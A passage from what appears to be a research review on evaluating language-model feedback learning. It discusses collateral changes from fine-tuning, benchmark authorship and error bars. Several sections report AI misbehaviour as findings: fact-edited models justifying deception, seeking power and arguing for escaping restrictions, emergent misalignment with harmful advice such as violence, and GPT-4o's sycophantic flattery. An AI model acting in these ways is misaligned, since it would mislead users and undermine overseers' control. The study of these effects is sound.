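To test whether the search finds a known change, the researchers told one copy of a Gemini model to answer as a particular kind of person, such as a Hindu or someone interested in art. They ran the search four times for each of 36 personas. Every run produced at least one hypothesis that identified the persona from prompts about something else. On average, 65% of the prompt groups led to such a hypothesis, but only 10% did for a persona opposed to LGBTQ rights, probably because the model was reluctant to play it. This is a fairly easy test, since a persona affects far more answers than a request about emojis should.

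### What the search found in three changed models

Pope and colleagues then applied the search to three real changes: training an eight-billion-parameter Llama model on reasoning written by DeepSeek-R1, using ROME to edit ten facts in a Llama 3 model, and trying to make Llama 2 forget Harry Potter. The table shows how many hypotheses passed, averaged over three runs, with their mean AUC in brackets.

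| Change | Persona, of 135 | BOLD, of 50 | TruthfulQA, of 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on reasoning | 108 (0.74) | 25.3 (0.70) | 12.7 (0.71) |
| Ten edited facts | 41 (0.63) | 37.3 (0.71) | 12.7 (0.71) |
| Forgetting Harry Potter | 0 | 10 (0.59) | 0.7 (0.58) |

A conventional test of the edited model measured the probability it assigned to "Yes" and "No" when asked whether it agreed with each Persona statement. Across the 135 categories, the average shift was about 0.015 on a scale from 0 to 1, so a tester would have concluded that the edits had not changed the model's character. Yet when the models responded to the same statements in their own words, an average of 41 hypotheses passed. The edited model often turned a conversational prompt into a questionnaire with rating scales, or used diagnostic labels.

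The edited model's output also included themes related to the edited facts. One edit gave Tirana, the capital of Albania, as the city where Abel Seyler lived when he died, and another placed a different man in Tajikistan. When asked to complete sentences about entertainers, the edited model often described them as exiles, political prisoners or winners of human rights awards, with links to Albania or the Soviet Union. The hypothesis describing this had an AUC of 0.877. Similar intrusions appeared in 15 of the BOLD hypotheses and 11 of the TruthfulQA ones from a single run. Pope and colleagues suggest that the edits affected other contexts, and that the questionnaires came from the format of the editing prompts. Repeating the experiment with ten facts about a different subject, such as Brazilian footballers, would test the first explanation directly.

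They also report that the edited model was more willing to justify deception and seek power, but the evidence is weaker. One hypothesis, that the edited model more often argued for escaping its restrictions, had an AUC of 0.584 on its own group of prompts. On other groups, its AUC was 0.492, which is no better than guessing.

The search found that the model made to forget Harry Potter left more sentences unfinished and gave vaguer or less accurate facts about people and institutions. None of the hypotheses describing these changes mentioned Harry Potter. The search found nothing on Persona, even though each hypothesis there had 400 ratings, twice as many as for the Harry Potter model, so a lack of ratings is unlikely to explain the different results.

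The results for training on reasoning are harder to interpret. The trained model rejected harmful requests more consistently and more often described itself as an AI, and the researchers suggest that these behaviors came from DeepSeek's own training on human feedback. But the original model's answers rambled, repeated the prompt and claimed a human life story, which is typical of a model without chat training. If the original model had no chat training, training it on almost any assistant's answers might have had much of the same effect.

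A hypothesis that passes the blind test may still be wrong in some details, because GPT-5 tends to bundle several differences into one description and the judge can use any one of them to tell the models apart. Passing is good evidence that the models differ, but weaker evidence for each part of the description. GPT-5's final summary of recurring themes has no statistical test of its own.

The number of passing hypotheses also can't serve as a score for collateral change, because it depends on the prompts, the number of ratings and the judge. When the researchers replaced Qwen as the judge with a small Gemini or GPT-5 model, the total for the edited model across all three banks fell from 88 to 42 or 50, depending on the judge. For the Harry Potter model it fell from ten to one or two, so that finding in particular needs another check. The ranking of the three changes stayed the same.

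The search costs only about nine US cents per hypothesis, but it would need some adjustment for feedback about style, because GPT-5 is instructed to concentrate on content more than style or formatting and might miss stray emojis. The search is also poor at finding rare changes. If a model added emojis to 5% of its physics answers, GPT-5 would see about one example among 20 answers. If the judge spotted every case but its other ratings were uninformative, the AUC would be only about 0.53, compared with about 0.57 for the weakest hypotheses that passed.

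### Asking for one quality and getting another

Collateral change can also come from how a model interprets a word in the feedback. In *Uncovering Gaps in How Humans and LLMs Interpret Subjective Language*, Jones, Patrawala and Steinhardt (2025) searched for adjectives that also add an unwanted quality to a model's writing. They looked for pairs of words that affect the writing in similar ways but that people would not expect to go together.

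They begin by having the model edit an answer to be, for example, more humorous. They then calculate how the internal representation of a neutral prompt, one that asks for an edit without saying what kind, would have to change to make the humorous version more probable:

v(w) = average over prompts of ∇ log p(o_w | x)

Here x is the neutral prompt, o_w is the answer edited to fit the word w, and ∇ is the gradient, which gives the direction of change that raises the probability fastest. Averaging over 100 prompts gives one direction per word. If the directions for "humorous" and "melodramatic" are nearly the same, the model probably changes its text in similar ways for both words.

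For each of 1,260 word pairs, three human workers said whether they would expect an edit that adds one quality to also add the other. The researchers kept only the pairs on which all three agreed. A pair becomes a candidate side effect when the model treats the words as similar but the workers found the combination unexpected.

The researchers then tested 30 candidate pairs of qualities on 100 new prompts each. The model edited one answer for one quality in the pair and edited a control without being given a quality. GPT-4 then chose which of the two showed more of the other quality. For Llama 3 8B, the answer edited for a quality showed more of the unexpected one in 85.6% of comparisons on average. The average was 43.2% for pairs that people called unexpected but that the researchers had not selected using the model's directions. Edits for humour made the text more melodramatic than the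 control in all 100 comparisons.

In a second task, the model wrote articles and letters from scratch. Asking for enthusiasm made the text more dishonest in 97 of 100 comparisons. For example, Llama wrote an enthusiastic article about the James Webb Space Telescope that presented the discovery of water vapour on Mars as a major breakthrough in the search for extraterrestrial life.

Jones and colleagues checked GPT-4's judgements on 200 comparisons covering two word pairs, with three people judging each comparison. GPT-4 agreed with the majority 84% of the time, compared with 91% for individual annotators, though the human figure is biased upward because each annotator's own vote helps form the majority. In the 75% of cases where all three people agreed, GPT-4 agreed with them 97% of the time. People saw the predicted side effect in 97% of cases and GPT-4 in 86%, so GPT-4 does not seem to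 have overestimated how common the side effects were, at least for those two pairs.

The results give little information about how large the side effects were. A slightly melodramatic joke counts as much as a wildly melodramatic one, so 100 out of 100 means only that the difference was consistent. The prompts also favoured strong effects. The researchers asked for text that was as humorous or enthusiastic as possible, and the original answers in the editing task were about ethical questions such as the use of prison labour, where jokes can easily seem callous. The researchers also told workers to label any change that made the text insulting, angry or hateful "unexpected", so some of these pairs may surprise people less than the label suggests.

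These side effects could also affect training. C3PO trains on answers that Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 rewrote to fit the feedback, and Jones and colleagues found that the same model's humorous edits were more offensive than the control in all 100 comparisons. If feedback asked for more humour, the training pairs could include that offensiveness, and the DPO term could amplify it. S_in would measure only whether the answers had become more humorous.

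### When narrow training changes unrelated answers

The best-known collateral change from fine-tuning was discovered by accident. Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o only on insecure code, as Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) recount in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*. The model then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. For example, it suggested violence as a way to make money quickly. Betley and colleagues first reported this in 2025 and called it emergent misalignment.

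The original evaluation used eight open questions. An LLM judge scored each answer from 0 to 100 for coherence and for alignment, which roughly means how far the answer was from harmful or hostile behaviour. The usual measure is the share of coherent answers with an alignment score below 30. This revealed the effect, but with so few questions the rate depends heavily on which ones the tester chooses. The rate also varies with the judge and the cut-off, and a model that has only become less capable can look misaligned.

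Domingues and colleagues address this with 3,202 test items covering eight kinds of behaviour, including deception, discrimination and sycophancy (excessive agreement or flattery). They compare each model with itself before training and leave out test items from the training domain, such as requests for malware when the model was trained on insecure code. For 12 of their 13 training sets, they also trained a control on the same prompts with good answers. The controls showed almost no increase in misaligned behaviour, so the bad answers caused the spread, not further training alone. Models with nearly the same overall rate could differ greatly in which behaviours had changed, which a single score would not show.

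Later work suggests the effect is less random than it first seemed. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) tested trained models on 822 prompts from real chatbot conversations. Before training, they measured how close each prompt was to the training data in the model's internal representations. The trained models tended to give more harmful answers to closer prompts. The rank correlation between distance and harm averaged −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and training set, and was close to zero for the same models before training.

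That figure overstates how well distance predicts a single answer, because Li and colleagues averaged the harm scores over groups of up to 20 prompts and reported the model layer that gave the strongest result. Their judge's scores also had a correlation of only about 0.6 with human scores on 200 answers. Still, the pattern held across many layers. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) likewise found that the effect varied across questions and was partly predictable from the model's activations before training.

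This supports using near-scope prompts in tests of verbal feedback, but how similar prompts seem to a person may be a poor guide to which ones are close. When Li and colleagues rewrote training examples from advice to code, or from code to advice, while keeping their content, the rate of misaligned answers fell by 52.5% on average. After giving feedback about Python code, a tester might therefore check for changes in responses to other prompts with the same format, as well as prompts on related subjects.

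Researchers disagree on how common emergent misalignment is. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) reproduced it in GPT-4o but found it consistently in only 2 of 12 open models when they repeated the training with different random seeds. Larger models were more susceptible, which may partly explain why Li and colleagues, whose models had 14 to 32 billion parameters, saw it in every setting. Domingues and colleagues trained each model only once on each dataset, so we can't tell how much their results depend on the seed.

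Schreiber and Goldstein also found that misalignment appeared late, after the model had nearly finished learning the intended task. In a second experiment with medical data, stopping training early avoided the spread to untruthful answers in 67% of cases. Someone training a model on verbal feedback could test it at several points during training, since a final score can't show whether the collateral change appeared alongside the intended behaviour or after it.

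### Side effects that appeared after release

Developers discover some collateral changes only after the public starts using a model. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later and described what had gone wrong in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

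Before releasing the update, OpenAI ran its usual automated evaluations and safety tests, had experts try the model, and gave it to a small number of users to compare with the old version. The automated results looked good, and those users seemed to like the new model. Some experts said its behaviour felt slightly off, but the company released it anyway. None of the tests OpenAI used to decide on the release measured sycophancy specifically.

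User ratings were a particularly poor safeguard here because people often like answers that agree with them. The update had also added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, so checking whether users liked the answers couldn't easily catch any fault this caused. OpenAI thought the new reward had weakened the main one, which had been limiting sycophancy.

This case is strong evidence that a collateral change can pass a large company's tests and reach the public, but much weaker evidence about the cause. The update combined several changes, including the new reward, newer data and a different use of memory. OpenAI initially judged that each had looked beneficial alone but that together they may have made the model more sycophantic. To isolate the cause, someone would have to train versions that each leave out one change and compare them. The goblin habit was easier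 to trace because the words are easy to count and OpenAI could identify a reward that favoured them.

An open-ended comparison of the old and new GPT-4o might have detected the sycophancy, since it affected many ordinary conversations. But the prompts would have had to include something the model could flatter, such as a user's business plan or an angry account of a quarrel. Prompts made of sentence openings from Wikipedia would probably not have revealed it. Once a search finds such a change, developers can write a fixed test for it and run it on every later update.

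## Feedback and test prompts written by people and by models

Language models now write much of the material used to test whether a model follows feedback in scope. Such a test needs feedback, test prompts, gold labels and scores. Each can come from a different source, so calling a whole benchmark human-written or synthetic is not very informative. The table shows who supplied each part in three of the main tests.

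| | *RLVF* | *BenchPreS* | *PairPref* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feedback or preferences | 50 items from the researchers, 50 from GPT-4 | Chosen by the researchers | 45 preferences, origin not explained |
| Test prompts | GPT-4, plus general prompts from a public dataset | A fixed template, filled with recipients and tasks from an earlier benchmark | GPT-5.5 |
| Gold labels | Follow from what GPT-4 was asked to write | Three of the researchers | Follow from what GPT-5.5 was asked to write; DeepSeek V4 Flash checked them |
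| Scores | GPT-4, with simple rules for 14 feedbacks | DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek V4 Flash for written answers; no judge for multiple choice |

GPT-4 wrote half of the feedback in *RLVF*, and for that half it also supplied nearly all of the prompts, the labels and the scores. Lu and colleagues used DeepSeek V4 Flash to screen their pairs and to score the written answers, including those of DeepSeek V4 Pro, a model from the same company. Using one model for several steps can hide its misreading of the feedback. For example, if GPT-4 treats "brand naming" as covering only companies, it will write no in-scope prompts about naming a podcast, and the test won't measure how a model handles them.

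Lu and colleagues also list how the items in 11 related benchmarks were validated. The people involved mostly checked and edited items. Two people independently reviewed each item in OP-Bench, and people verified the PersistBench items that remained after models had filtered them. CIMemories, a benchmark about disclosing personal information, used language models with assigned personas to label its items. Yoon and colleagues took their situations from CIMemories but had people write new labels.

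### The two halves of the feedback in RLVF

Stephan and colleagues wrote half of their feedback themselves and labelled it "human", though one idea came from a suggestion on social media. They generated the other half with GPT-4, using one prompt for feedback about style and formatting and another for content and tone. In both prompts, they asked GPT-4 to think of an effect, think of a domain where a model would not already show that effect, and join the two with a word such as "when", "for" or "in".

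Each prompt also contained five examples in the researchers' own style. One of them, "Be more concise when emailing my boss Jared", appears word for word in the human half. Another, about giving stories dramatic and negative endings, is nearly the same as a human item. The two halves are therefore not independent samples of what people and models would write.

They still differ a good deal, as a count of the printed lists shows.

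| Feature of the feedback | Researchers' 50 items | Ten examples shown to GPT-4 | GPT-4's 50 items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses "I", "me" or "my" | 16 | 6 | 0 |
| Names someone the user knows | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Explicitly forbids something | 9 | 0 | 0 |

GPT-4 followed the form of the examples but never wrote in the first person, although most of the examples did. Much of its feedback would suit a company's style guide, with domains such as customer support emails and a newsletter for a culinary school. None of its feedback forbids anything, possibly because none of the researchers' examples did, so GPT-4's half of the feedback doesn't need the extra test prompts that prohibitions require.

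The scope of "Always use some heart or kiss emoji when texting my girlfriend Maddie" is easy to check, because a message is either to Maddie or it isn't. But the instruction probably has unwritten exceptions, despite the word "always". Few people would want a kiss emoji in a message telling her that her grandmother is in hospital. GPT-4's "Use alliteration creatively for brand naming suggestions" doesn't involve a relationship that would create such exceptions. The difficulty is deciding what it covers, such as whether a podcast or a school sports team counts as a brand.

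The feedback the researchers wrote is not typical of users either. One piece requires answers about HIV/AIDS in Rwanda to begin with the word "The", which a program can easily check but a user is unlikely to want. GPT-4's request for bold key points in executive summaries is closer to what an office worker might type.

The human-written list contains one accidental conflict of the kind real users create. One item is a request that all science fiction stories be about dinosaurs, and another is a request for gibberish whenever the subject is dinosaurs. A model that followed both would write every science fiction story for this user in gibberish. Stephan and colleagues did not have to resolve this conflict because they trained most feedback one item at a time.

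Their abstract claims success "for both human- and GPT-4-generated high-level feedback", but their main table pools the halves, and the February 2024 version of the paper gives no separate scores. Separate scores would be hard to interpret anyway:

- All 14 feedbacks scored by simple rules are in the human half, so the scoring method differs between the halves.
- The ten feedbacks used to tune the training settings also came from the human half, which could favour it.
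- Some of GPT-4's items ask for things a model probably does already, such as sounding sceptical about conspiracy theories. These items leave less room for a high S_in.

### What the test prompts leave out of the feedback

GPT-4 wrote the in-scope and near-scope prompts for both the researchers' feedback and its own, without seeing the full feedback. The templates for this step include the domain, such as "texting my boss Jared", but not the effect. GPT-4 had already supplied the domain and effect separately for its own feedback, and someone presumably split the researchers' sentences in the same way.

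Having GPT-4 write prompts from the domain, without the effect, works when the domain alone determines the scope. It works less well for the researchers' request that advice on difficult life situations "always include a lighthearted but appropriate joke". The word "appropriate" suggests that a joke would be wrong in some situations, but it is part of the effect, so GPT-4 would not be given it. A question about coping with the death of a child would count as in scope because it falls inside the domain.

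In the human half, people thus wrote only the 50 sentences. If people express scope in subtler ways than GPT-4 does, the test prompts could fail to reflect that difference, so the models' answers would not show its effect.

### Removing unclear cases

The other two benchmarks have firmer labels, partly because their designers left out cases on which people might disagree. *BenchPreS* annotators could mark a preference "apply" only if using it would be both appropriate and helpful. They marked it "suppress" if using it would break the norms of the situation, introduce an unsuitable tone or distract from the task. They worked independently and did not see the designers' intended labels.

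The annotators seldom disagreed, but this overstates how often people would agree about preferences in general, because Yoon and colleagues had already dropped the situations on which judgements were less stable. For example, they removed distinctive formatting styles, which one annotator might find readable and another wrong for a formal letter.

For *PairPref*, the two people who checked 200 pairs agreed 99.25% of the time on whether the preference applied (397 of 400 judgements, with two situations per pair). Lu and colleagues had revised the situations in this sample and report it separately from the 1,227 pairs on which they tested models, so the figure is only indirect evidence about the labels in the main results. The figure also measures only the checkers' agreement with each other, and they could have agreed that a label was wrong.

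A good reason to remove unclear cases is that they can lower a model's score in a way a tester could not distinguish from real mistakes. Suppose people split evenly on the right label for a tenth of a benchmark's items. Whichever label the tester picks, a model that understood one particular user perfectly would be marked wrong on about half of those items and lose about 5 points.

Removing unclear cases makes a benchmark easier than ordinary use and can change which model looks best. Suppose a fifth of a user's prompts are unclear, and a model does what the user wanted on 95% of the clear ones and 60% of the unclear ones. It would score 95% on a benchmark of clear cases but succeed 88% of the time in ordinary use. A second model with rates of 97% and 50% would score higher on the benchmark but do slightly worse in ordinary use, at 87.6%.

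A tester could keep the unclear cases, record how many annotators chose each label, and report these cases separately. That would show whether a model's confidence drops where people disagree, but only the person who gave the feedback can confirm what they wanted. In some of these cases the best response is to ask. Yoon and colleagues accept that confirming the user's intent could help, but point out that it suits automated assistants poorly because they have to reply without the user present.

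### What users write when an answer is wrong

Real conversations contain plenty of feedback, but little of it resembles the test sentences. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) used a language model to find feedback in ShareLM, a collection of conversations between people and language models, and sort it into five kinds. These are repeating or rephrasing the request, pointing out a mistake and correcting it, pointing out a mistake without correcting it, asking for clarification, and praising the answer. Each is a reaction to one answer, and none covers a standing instruction such as "no emojis in emails to my boss".

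After excluding praise, the researchers used Gemini 3 Flash to classify whether each remaining piece of feedback contained something useful for every future user who asked the same question. It classified 47.9% as meeting this criterion. A person who reviewed 165 of the classifications agreed with 86.1%, disagreed with 7.3% and lacked the knowledge to judge the rest.

The study's filter was meant to remove feedback such as a user asking for a pasta recipe and later saying that it should be vegan. Removing it made sense for the study's goal of improving answers for everyone, but this kind of feedback is useful for testing scope. The remark could apply to this recipe, to all recipes or only to dinners with a certain guest, and the user hasn't said which. The discarded 52.1% may also include complaints with nothing specific to act on, since those would fail the filter too. The study suggests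 that a large share of real feedback is either personal or too vague to use without knowing more about the user.

A researcher could turn this material into a test by asking users, soon after they complain, where else they want the change to apply. Their answers would be gold labels that no outside annotator could supply.

### Whether a model can supply the same feedback

Don-Yehiya and colleagues also measured how much feedback helps a model repair an answer. They used 1,000 examples from real conversations and 2,000 artificial ones. Gemini 3 Flash made the artificial ones by damaging good answers to 500 difficult prompts in four ways, such as naming the wrong programming library or reversing a condition. It also wrote the feedback a user might give about each fault.

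Gemini 3 Flash and the smaller Qwen3-8B then revised every answer twice, once with the feedback and once with only a request to improve it. The table shows how often the revision fixed the fault, according to Gemini 3.1 Pro.

| Source of the feedback | Gemini 3 Flash, without | Gemini 3 Flash, with | Qwen3-8B, without | Qwen3-8B, with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model, about a fault it had introduced | 86.3% | 95.6% | 42.7% | 77.9% |
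| User, in a real conversation | 70% | 89% | 26% | 53% |

User feedback helped the two models by 19 and 27 percentage points. The figures for real conversations are rough, because the judge often disagreed with a human check of 63 of those revisions. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.24 for the real conversations and 0.81 for the artificial examples.

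Taken at face value, the second row also shows that Gemini 3 Flash could fix 70% of the problems users complained about without seeing the complaint. The word "unique" in the title fits the other 30% better. The experiment compares feedback with no feedback, so it can't show that feedback written by users works better than feedback written by a model. Model-written feedback also helped in the artificial examples, though the model that wrote it had caused the fault and so didn't have to find it.

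Work on repeated attempts gives clearer evidence that this knowledge is the deciding factor. *Seq@K* (Yen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gave models up to a fixed number of attempts at a task, with feedback after each failure. On one benchmark of reasoning with specialist knowledge, it measured how many of the requirements missed in a model's first attempt were met in its best later attempt. The results pool five models with 30 tasks each.

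| What the model received before trying again | Failed requirements repaired |
|---|---|
| Nothing, not even its earlier answer | 36.5% |
| Its earlier answers and the fact that they had failed | 34.4% |
| A critique by a model that had not seen the grading criteria | 36.8% |
| A critique by a model that had seen them | 73.8% |

A critique from a model that didn't know the grading criteria helped no more than a fresh attempt, while one from a model that did know them roughly doubled the repairs. In everyday use, the criteria are whatever the user has in mind. A model can state them, perhaps more clearly than the user would, but it has to learn them first. This limits how far model-written feedback can replace feedback from users, though the result comes from one benchmark. On programming tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.6 benefited from being told only that its code had failed, probably because it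 could work out why.

A judge that doesn't see the user's feedback is similarly limited. Don-Yehiya and colleagues took cases where only the revision made with feedback had fixed the fault, and showed Gemini 3.1 Pro both revisions and the user's original request, but not the feedback. For real conversations, it preferred the corrected answer in only 34% of cases when Gemini 3 Flash had written the revisions and 54% when Qwen3-8B had. The weak agreement about what counts as fixed makes these percentages uncertain. For artificial examples, the figures were 54.6% and 80.9%, which are more reliable but still show many errors. A test of verbal feedback should therefore show the judge the feedback, as *RLVF* and *BenchPreS* both do.

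Even clear feedback often fails to produce the requested change. Yen and colleagues collected 842 revisions from four benchmarks and had Claude Opus 5.5 compare each with the feedback before it. By this measure, 44% of the revisions addressed all of the feedback, 34% addressed some of it and 22% addressed none. In one case, GPT-5.2 had instructions to act as an adviser on side jobs and decline other topics. It answered a question about whether AI makes painting irrelevant, and the feedback was that it should have declined. In each revision it kept defending painting and changed only the side job it recommended, from painting at live events to pet portraits and then to commissions.

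Some revisions addressed all the feedback but still failed because they broke a requirement that the earlier answer had met. This kind of collateral change within a single answer was most common on tasks with many requirements. The feedback in these experiments came from graders, software tests and model critics, so it was often more specific than a user's complaint would be. These rates may not carry over to feedback from users, but they show that a model can make unwanted changes even when the feedback is precise.

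### The case for each kind of author

The plainest argument for using models is that they save time. *RLVF* needed 96,000 near-scope prompts, which would take a person 1,600 hours at one a minute. Models also give the tester more control. GPT-5.5 could write the matched situations in *PairPref* to order, whereas such pairs rarely occur in real conversations. Yoon and colleagues chose invented users partly because real profiles would raise privacy and consent problems, and because they could keep the memories the same while varying the recipient.

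Model-written items can also be hard. Every model that had to write its own answers failed on the situations GPT-5.5 wrote. But model-written items may lack the difficulty of a request written by someone who knows their own circumstances and leaves most of them out. The vegan remark and the message to Maddie both depend on facts that the user never states. People also contradict themselves over time and complain in the middle of doing something else.

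A model can imitate these features if a tester asks for them, but the tester must know about them first. GPT-4 wrote no prohibitions when none of its examples contained one. Real feedback is therefore useful even to testers who plan to generate most of a test, because they can learn from it which kinds of request to ask the model for.

Authorship might affect models' rankings as well as their scores. Yen and colleagues found that feedback can change the gap between the best and worst model. On one set of programming tasks, the gap grew from 10.8 percentage points over five independent attempts to 51.7 when models could see which tests they had failed. On a set of tasks about following complex instructions, it shrank from 33.3 points without feedback to 6.7 with it. The study did not compare human and model authors, so these results are only a reason to expect that authorship could matter.

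### An experiment that would isolate authorship

To measure how the feedback's author affects the results, a tester would need to keep the topics and test prompts the same and vary only who writes the feedback. Splitting the existing *RLVF* results by author would not isolate this effect, because the two halves cover different topics.

One version of the test would start with 50 regular users of an assistant. Each user picks a change they want and writes the feedback in their own words. The tester reduces this feedback to a brief that gives the change and its scope, such as "no emojis" and "emails to my manager", and a model writes its own feedback from the brief. A third party who has seen only the brief writes the test prompts. The user marks the prompts where the change should apply, and these marks serve as the gold labels for both the user's feedback and the model's.

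The same model would receive each version separately, and the same judge would score the answers. Because the two versions share a topic, a difference in S_in or S_out can't come from one topic being easier than another. If the tester used C3PO, it would generate different training prompts from each version. That is acceptable as long as the test prompts stay fixed, because the training prompts are part of how C3PO processes feedback.

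The user's marks might reveal exceptions that neither version mentions, such as the message about Maddie's grandmother. A model would then lose points even if it understood the feedback perfectly. Reporting results on those prompts separately would distinguish errors caused by incomplete feedback from errors in understanding it.

A second experiment would keep the feedback fixed and vary who writes the near-scope prompts. If overgeneralization were higher on prompts written by people, then C3PO's S_out on GPT-4's prompts would be low partly because those prompts were easier.

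## What small test sets and imperfect judges can show

An experiment on who writes the feedback, or any comparison of two methods, needs enough feedbacks to distinguish a real difference from chance. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) treats the questions in a test as a random draw from a much larger set that nobody has written down. Likewise, a tester who measures S_in on 100 feedbacks wants to learn about feedback that users haven't given yet. The standard error is the typical distance between a sample's average and the average over the larger set. The score plus or minus about two standard errors gives a 95% interval, which should contain the larger set's average in about 95 of 100 such experiments.

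### Counting feedbacks instead of prompts

Suppose a tester writes 1,000 prompts for "no emojis in emails to my boss". They will know very precisely how well the model follows that request, but have almost no idea how it will handle the next one. The standard error of S_in has a part for each source of variation:

SE² = σ_b² / F + σ_w² / (F · m)

F is the number of feedbacks, and m is the number of prompts for each. The spread of true scores is σ_b between feedbacks and σ_w between prompts for the same feedback. Using more prompts per feedback reduces only the uncertainty that comes from σ_w.

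We need the two spreads to use the formula, but Stephan and colleagues give only indirect evidence about them. They report C3PO's S_in as 0.563 ± 0.031 without defining the "±". Treating all of the roughly 19,200 in-scope test prompts as independent would give a standard error of at most 0.006, so 0.031 must be something else. A standard error over the 100 feedbacks fits well, and it implies that scores for single feedbacks have a standard deviation of about 0.31. If the "±" is a 95% interval instead, the errors calculated from it below are about twice as large as they should be.

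S_overall is probably more precise than the table suggests, because its printed errors don't follow from those for S_in and S_out. In all six rows, the printed error matches the root mean square of the S_in and S_out errors, to within rounding. For C3PO that gives 0.024. The correct figure would be 0.017 if the S_in and S_out errors were independent, and at most about 0.023 if they were correlated.

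The next table spreads 1,920 scored answers over different numbers of feedbacks. It uses the spread of 0.31 and assumes that σ_w is 0.5.

| Feedbacks | Prompts for each | Standard error of S_in |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,920 | 0.31 |
| 10 | 192 | 0.098 |
| 100 | about 19 | 0.033 |
| 192 | 10 | 0.025 |
| 960 | 2 | 0.015 |

With the same number of judgments, the error is four times smaller with 192 feedbacks than with ten. *RLVF* had a reason to prefer more prompts over more feedbacks, since each new feedback required generating data and training a model. A test that puts feedback in the prompt or in memory doesn't require those steps.

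### Differences that 100 feedbacks would miss

With a standard deviation of 0.31, the mean for each half of the *RLVF* feedback (human and GPT-4) has a standard error of about 0.044, and the difference between the two means has a standard error of about 0.062. Even if the paper had reported the halves separately, a gap of less than about 0.12 between them would have been indistinguishable from chance. The experiment would have an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of about 0.17.

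The 14 feedbacks that simple rules can score are an even smaller group, with a standard error of 0.083. Comparing their scores with those of the other 36 human-written feedbacks would be a weak check on GPT-4's judging, because it could detect only a gap above 0.19 and the two groups ask for different things. It would be much better to have GPT-4 score the answers to those 14 feedbacks as well and compare its verdicts with those of the rules, answer by answer, but Stephan and colleagues do not report doing this.

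Comparing two methods on the same feedbacks is more sensitive, because some feedbacks leave every method little room to improve, and subtracting one method's score from the other's removes that shared difficulty. Miller gives the standard error of such a paired difference as

SE_paired = √( SE_A² + SE_B² − 2 · r · SE_A · SE_B )

where r is the correlation between the two methods' scores. The in-context method's S_in was 0.114 higher than C3PO's. Without pairing, the 95% interval for that gap runs from 0.03 to 0.20. With a correlation of 0.5 it would run from 0.06 to 0.17. The actual correlation isn't in the paper, though anyone with the 100 pairs of scores could calculate it.

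Miller also gives a formula for the number of independent cases a test needs. For an 80% chance of detecting a true difference δ at the usual 5% level, it is

n = 7.85 · (variance of the paired difference) / δ²

Under the same assumptions, a tester would need about 275 feedbacks to detect a difference of 0.05 in S_in between two methods. With 100 feedbacks, the smallest difference they could reliably detect is about 0.08.

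### Repeated preferences and repeated users

*PairPref* has 1,227 pairs but only 45 preferences, or about 27 pairs per preference. If a model clings to the preference for hand-poured coffee in one situation, it will probably do so in others. Lu and colleagues calculate the interval with a bootstrap, which repeatedly draws a new sample from the data and recalculates the score. They draw whole preferences with all their pairs, which gives Claude Opus 5's selectivity of 64.9 an interval from 58.2 to 70.6, or about ±6 points. Treating the pairs as independent would give about ±3.

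An interval twice as wide corresponds to about a quarter of the sample. Survey statisticians express this through the design effect, the factor by which shared sources inflate the variance:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) · ρ

Here m is the number of items per source and ρ is the correlation between items from the same source. For Claude Opus 5, the two intervals imply a design effect of about 4.5 and a ρ of about 0.135, so the 1,227 pairs give about as much information as 270 independent pairs. Doubling the number of pairs while keeping the same 45 preferences would raise this effective number only to about 300, and adding more pairs could never raise it above 333. Spreading the existing number of pairs over 90 preferences would raise it to about 450.

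In *PairPref*'s choosing test, Kimi K3, GPT-6 Astra, GLM-5.3 and Gemini 3.5 Flash are within 1.6 points of each other. Even a paired comparison with a correlation of 0.5 would need a gap of about 6 points to tell two models apart, so the results can't reliably rank these four models. Claude Opus 5's 7.3-point lead over Kimi K3 might be just large enough.

Other benchmarks have similar problems. On DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, Miller found that allowing for shared passages tripled the standard error. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, measured the effect directly by drawing many samples of 100 school mathematics problems. The standard deviation of the score was 2.7 points when every problem came from a different template and 9.2 points when ten templates supplied ten problems each. In the second case, ordinary 95% intervals contained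 the true score only 51% of the time.

Resampling whole templates raised coverage only to 85%, because ten templates are too few to show how much templates differ. Coverage reached 93% with 20 templates and 97% with 50. *PairPref*, with 45 preferences, is probably large enough for the method it used, but *BenchPreS*, with ten users, may not be. Qiu found that taking ρ from earlier results on other questions brought coverage back to between 93% and 98%. A designer with few users could do the same if someone has published results for each user on a similar test.

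Yoon and colleagues report small "±" values, such as an AAR of 87.33% ± 0.34 for GPT-5.2, without defining them. About 660 of the 1,950 judgements concern preferences that the model should apply. If those judgements were independent, a standard error that accounted for the choice of items would be at least 0.75 points, even after averaging three answers to each request. Correlation between judgements from the same user would make it larger. The reported 0.34 must therefore leave out at least some of the variation from the choice of items. It most likely describes how much the score varied across the three sets of answers, so it indicates how much the score would change if the same ten users made the same requests again.

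Suppose a model's MR varies between users with a standard deviation of 15 points. Ten users would then give an interval of about ±11 points. That would still clearly separate Gemini 3 Pro (86%) from GPT-5.2 (41%), but not DeepSeek V3.2 (61%) from Llama 3.3 (58%). The 39 situations are also a sample, and every user shares them, so a full analysis would resample both users and situations.

### When nothing goes wrong in a small test

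The usual standard error rests on the central limit theorem, which describes averages of many independent values. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) argue that relying on the theorem usually makes error bars much too small on small, specialised benchmarks. They advise against using it with fewer than "a few hundred datapoints", and few test sets in this field would reach that number if we counted each feedback or each user as one datapoint.

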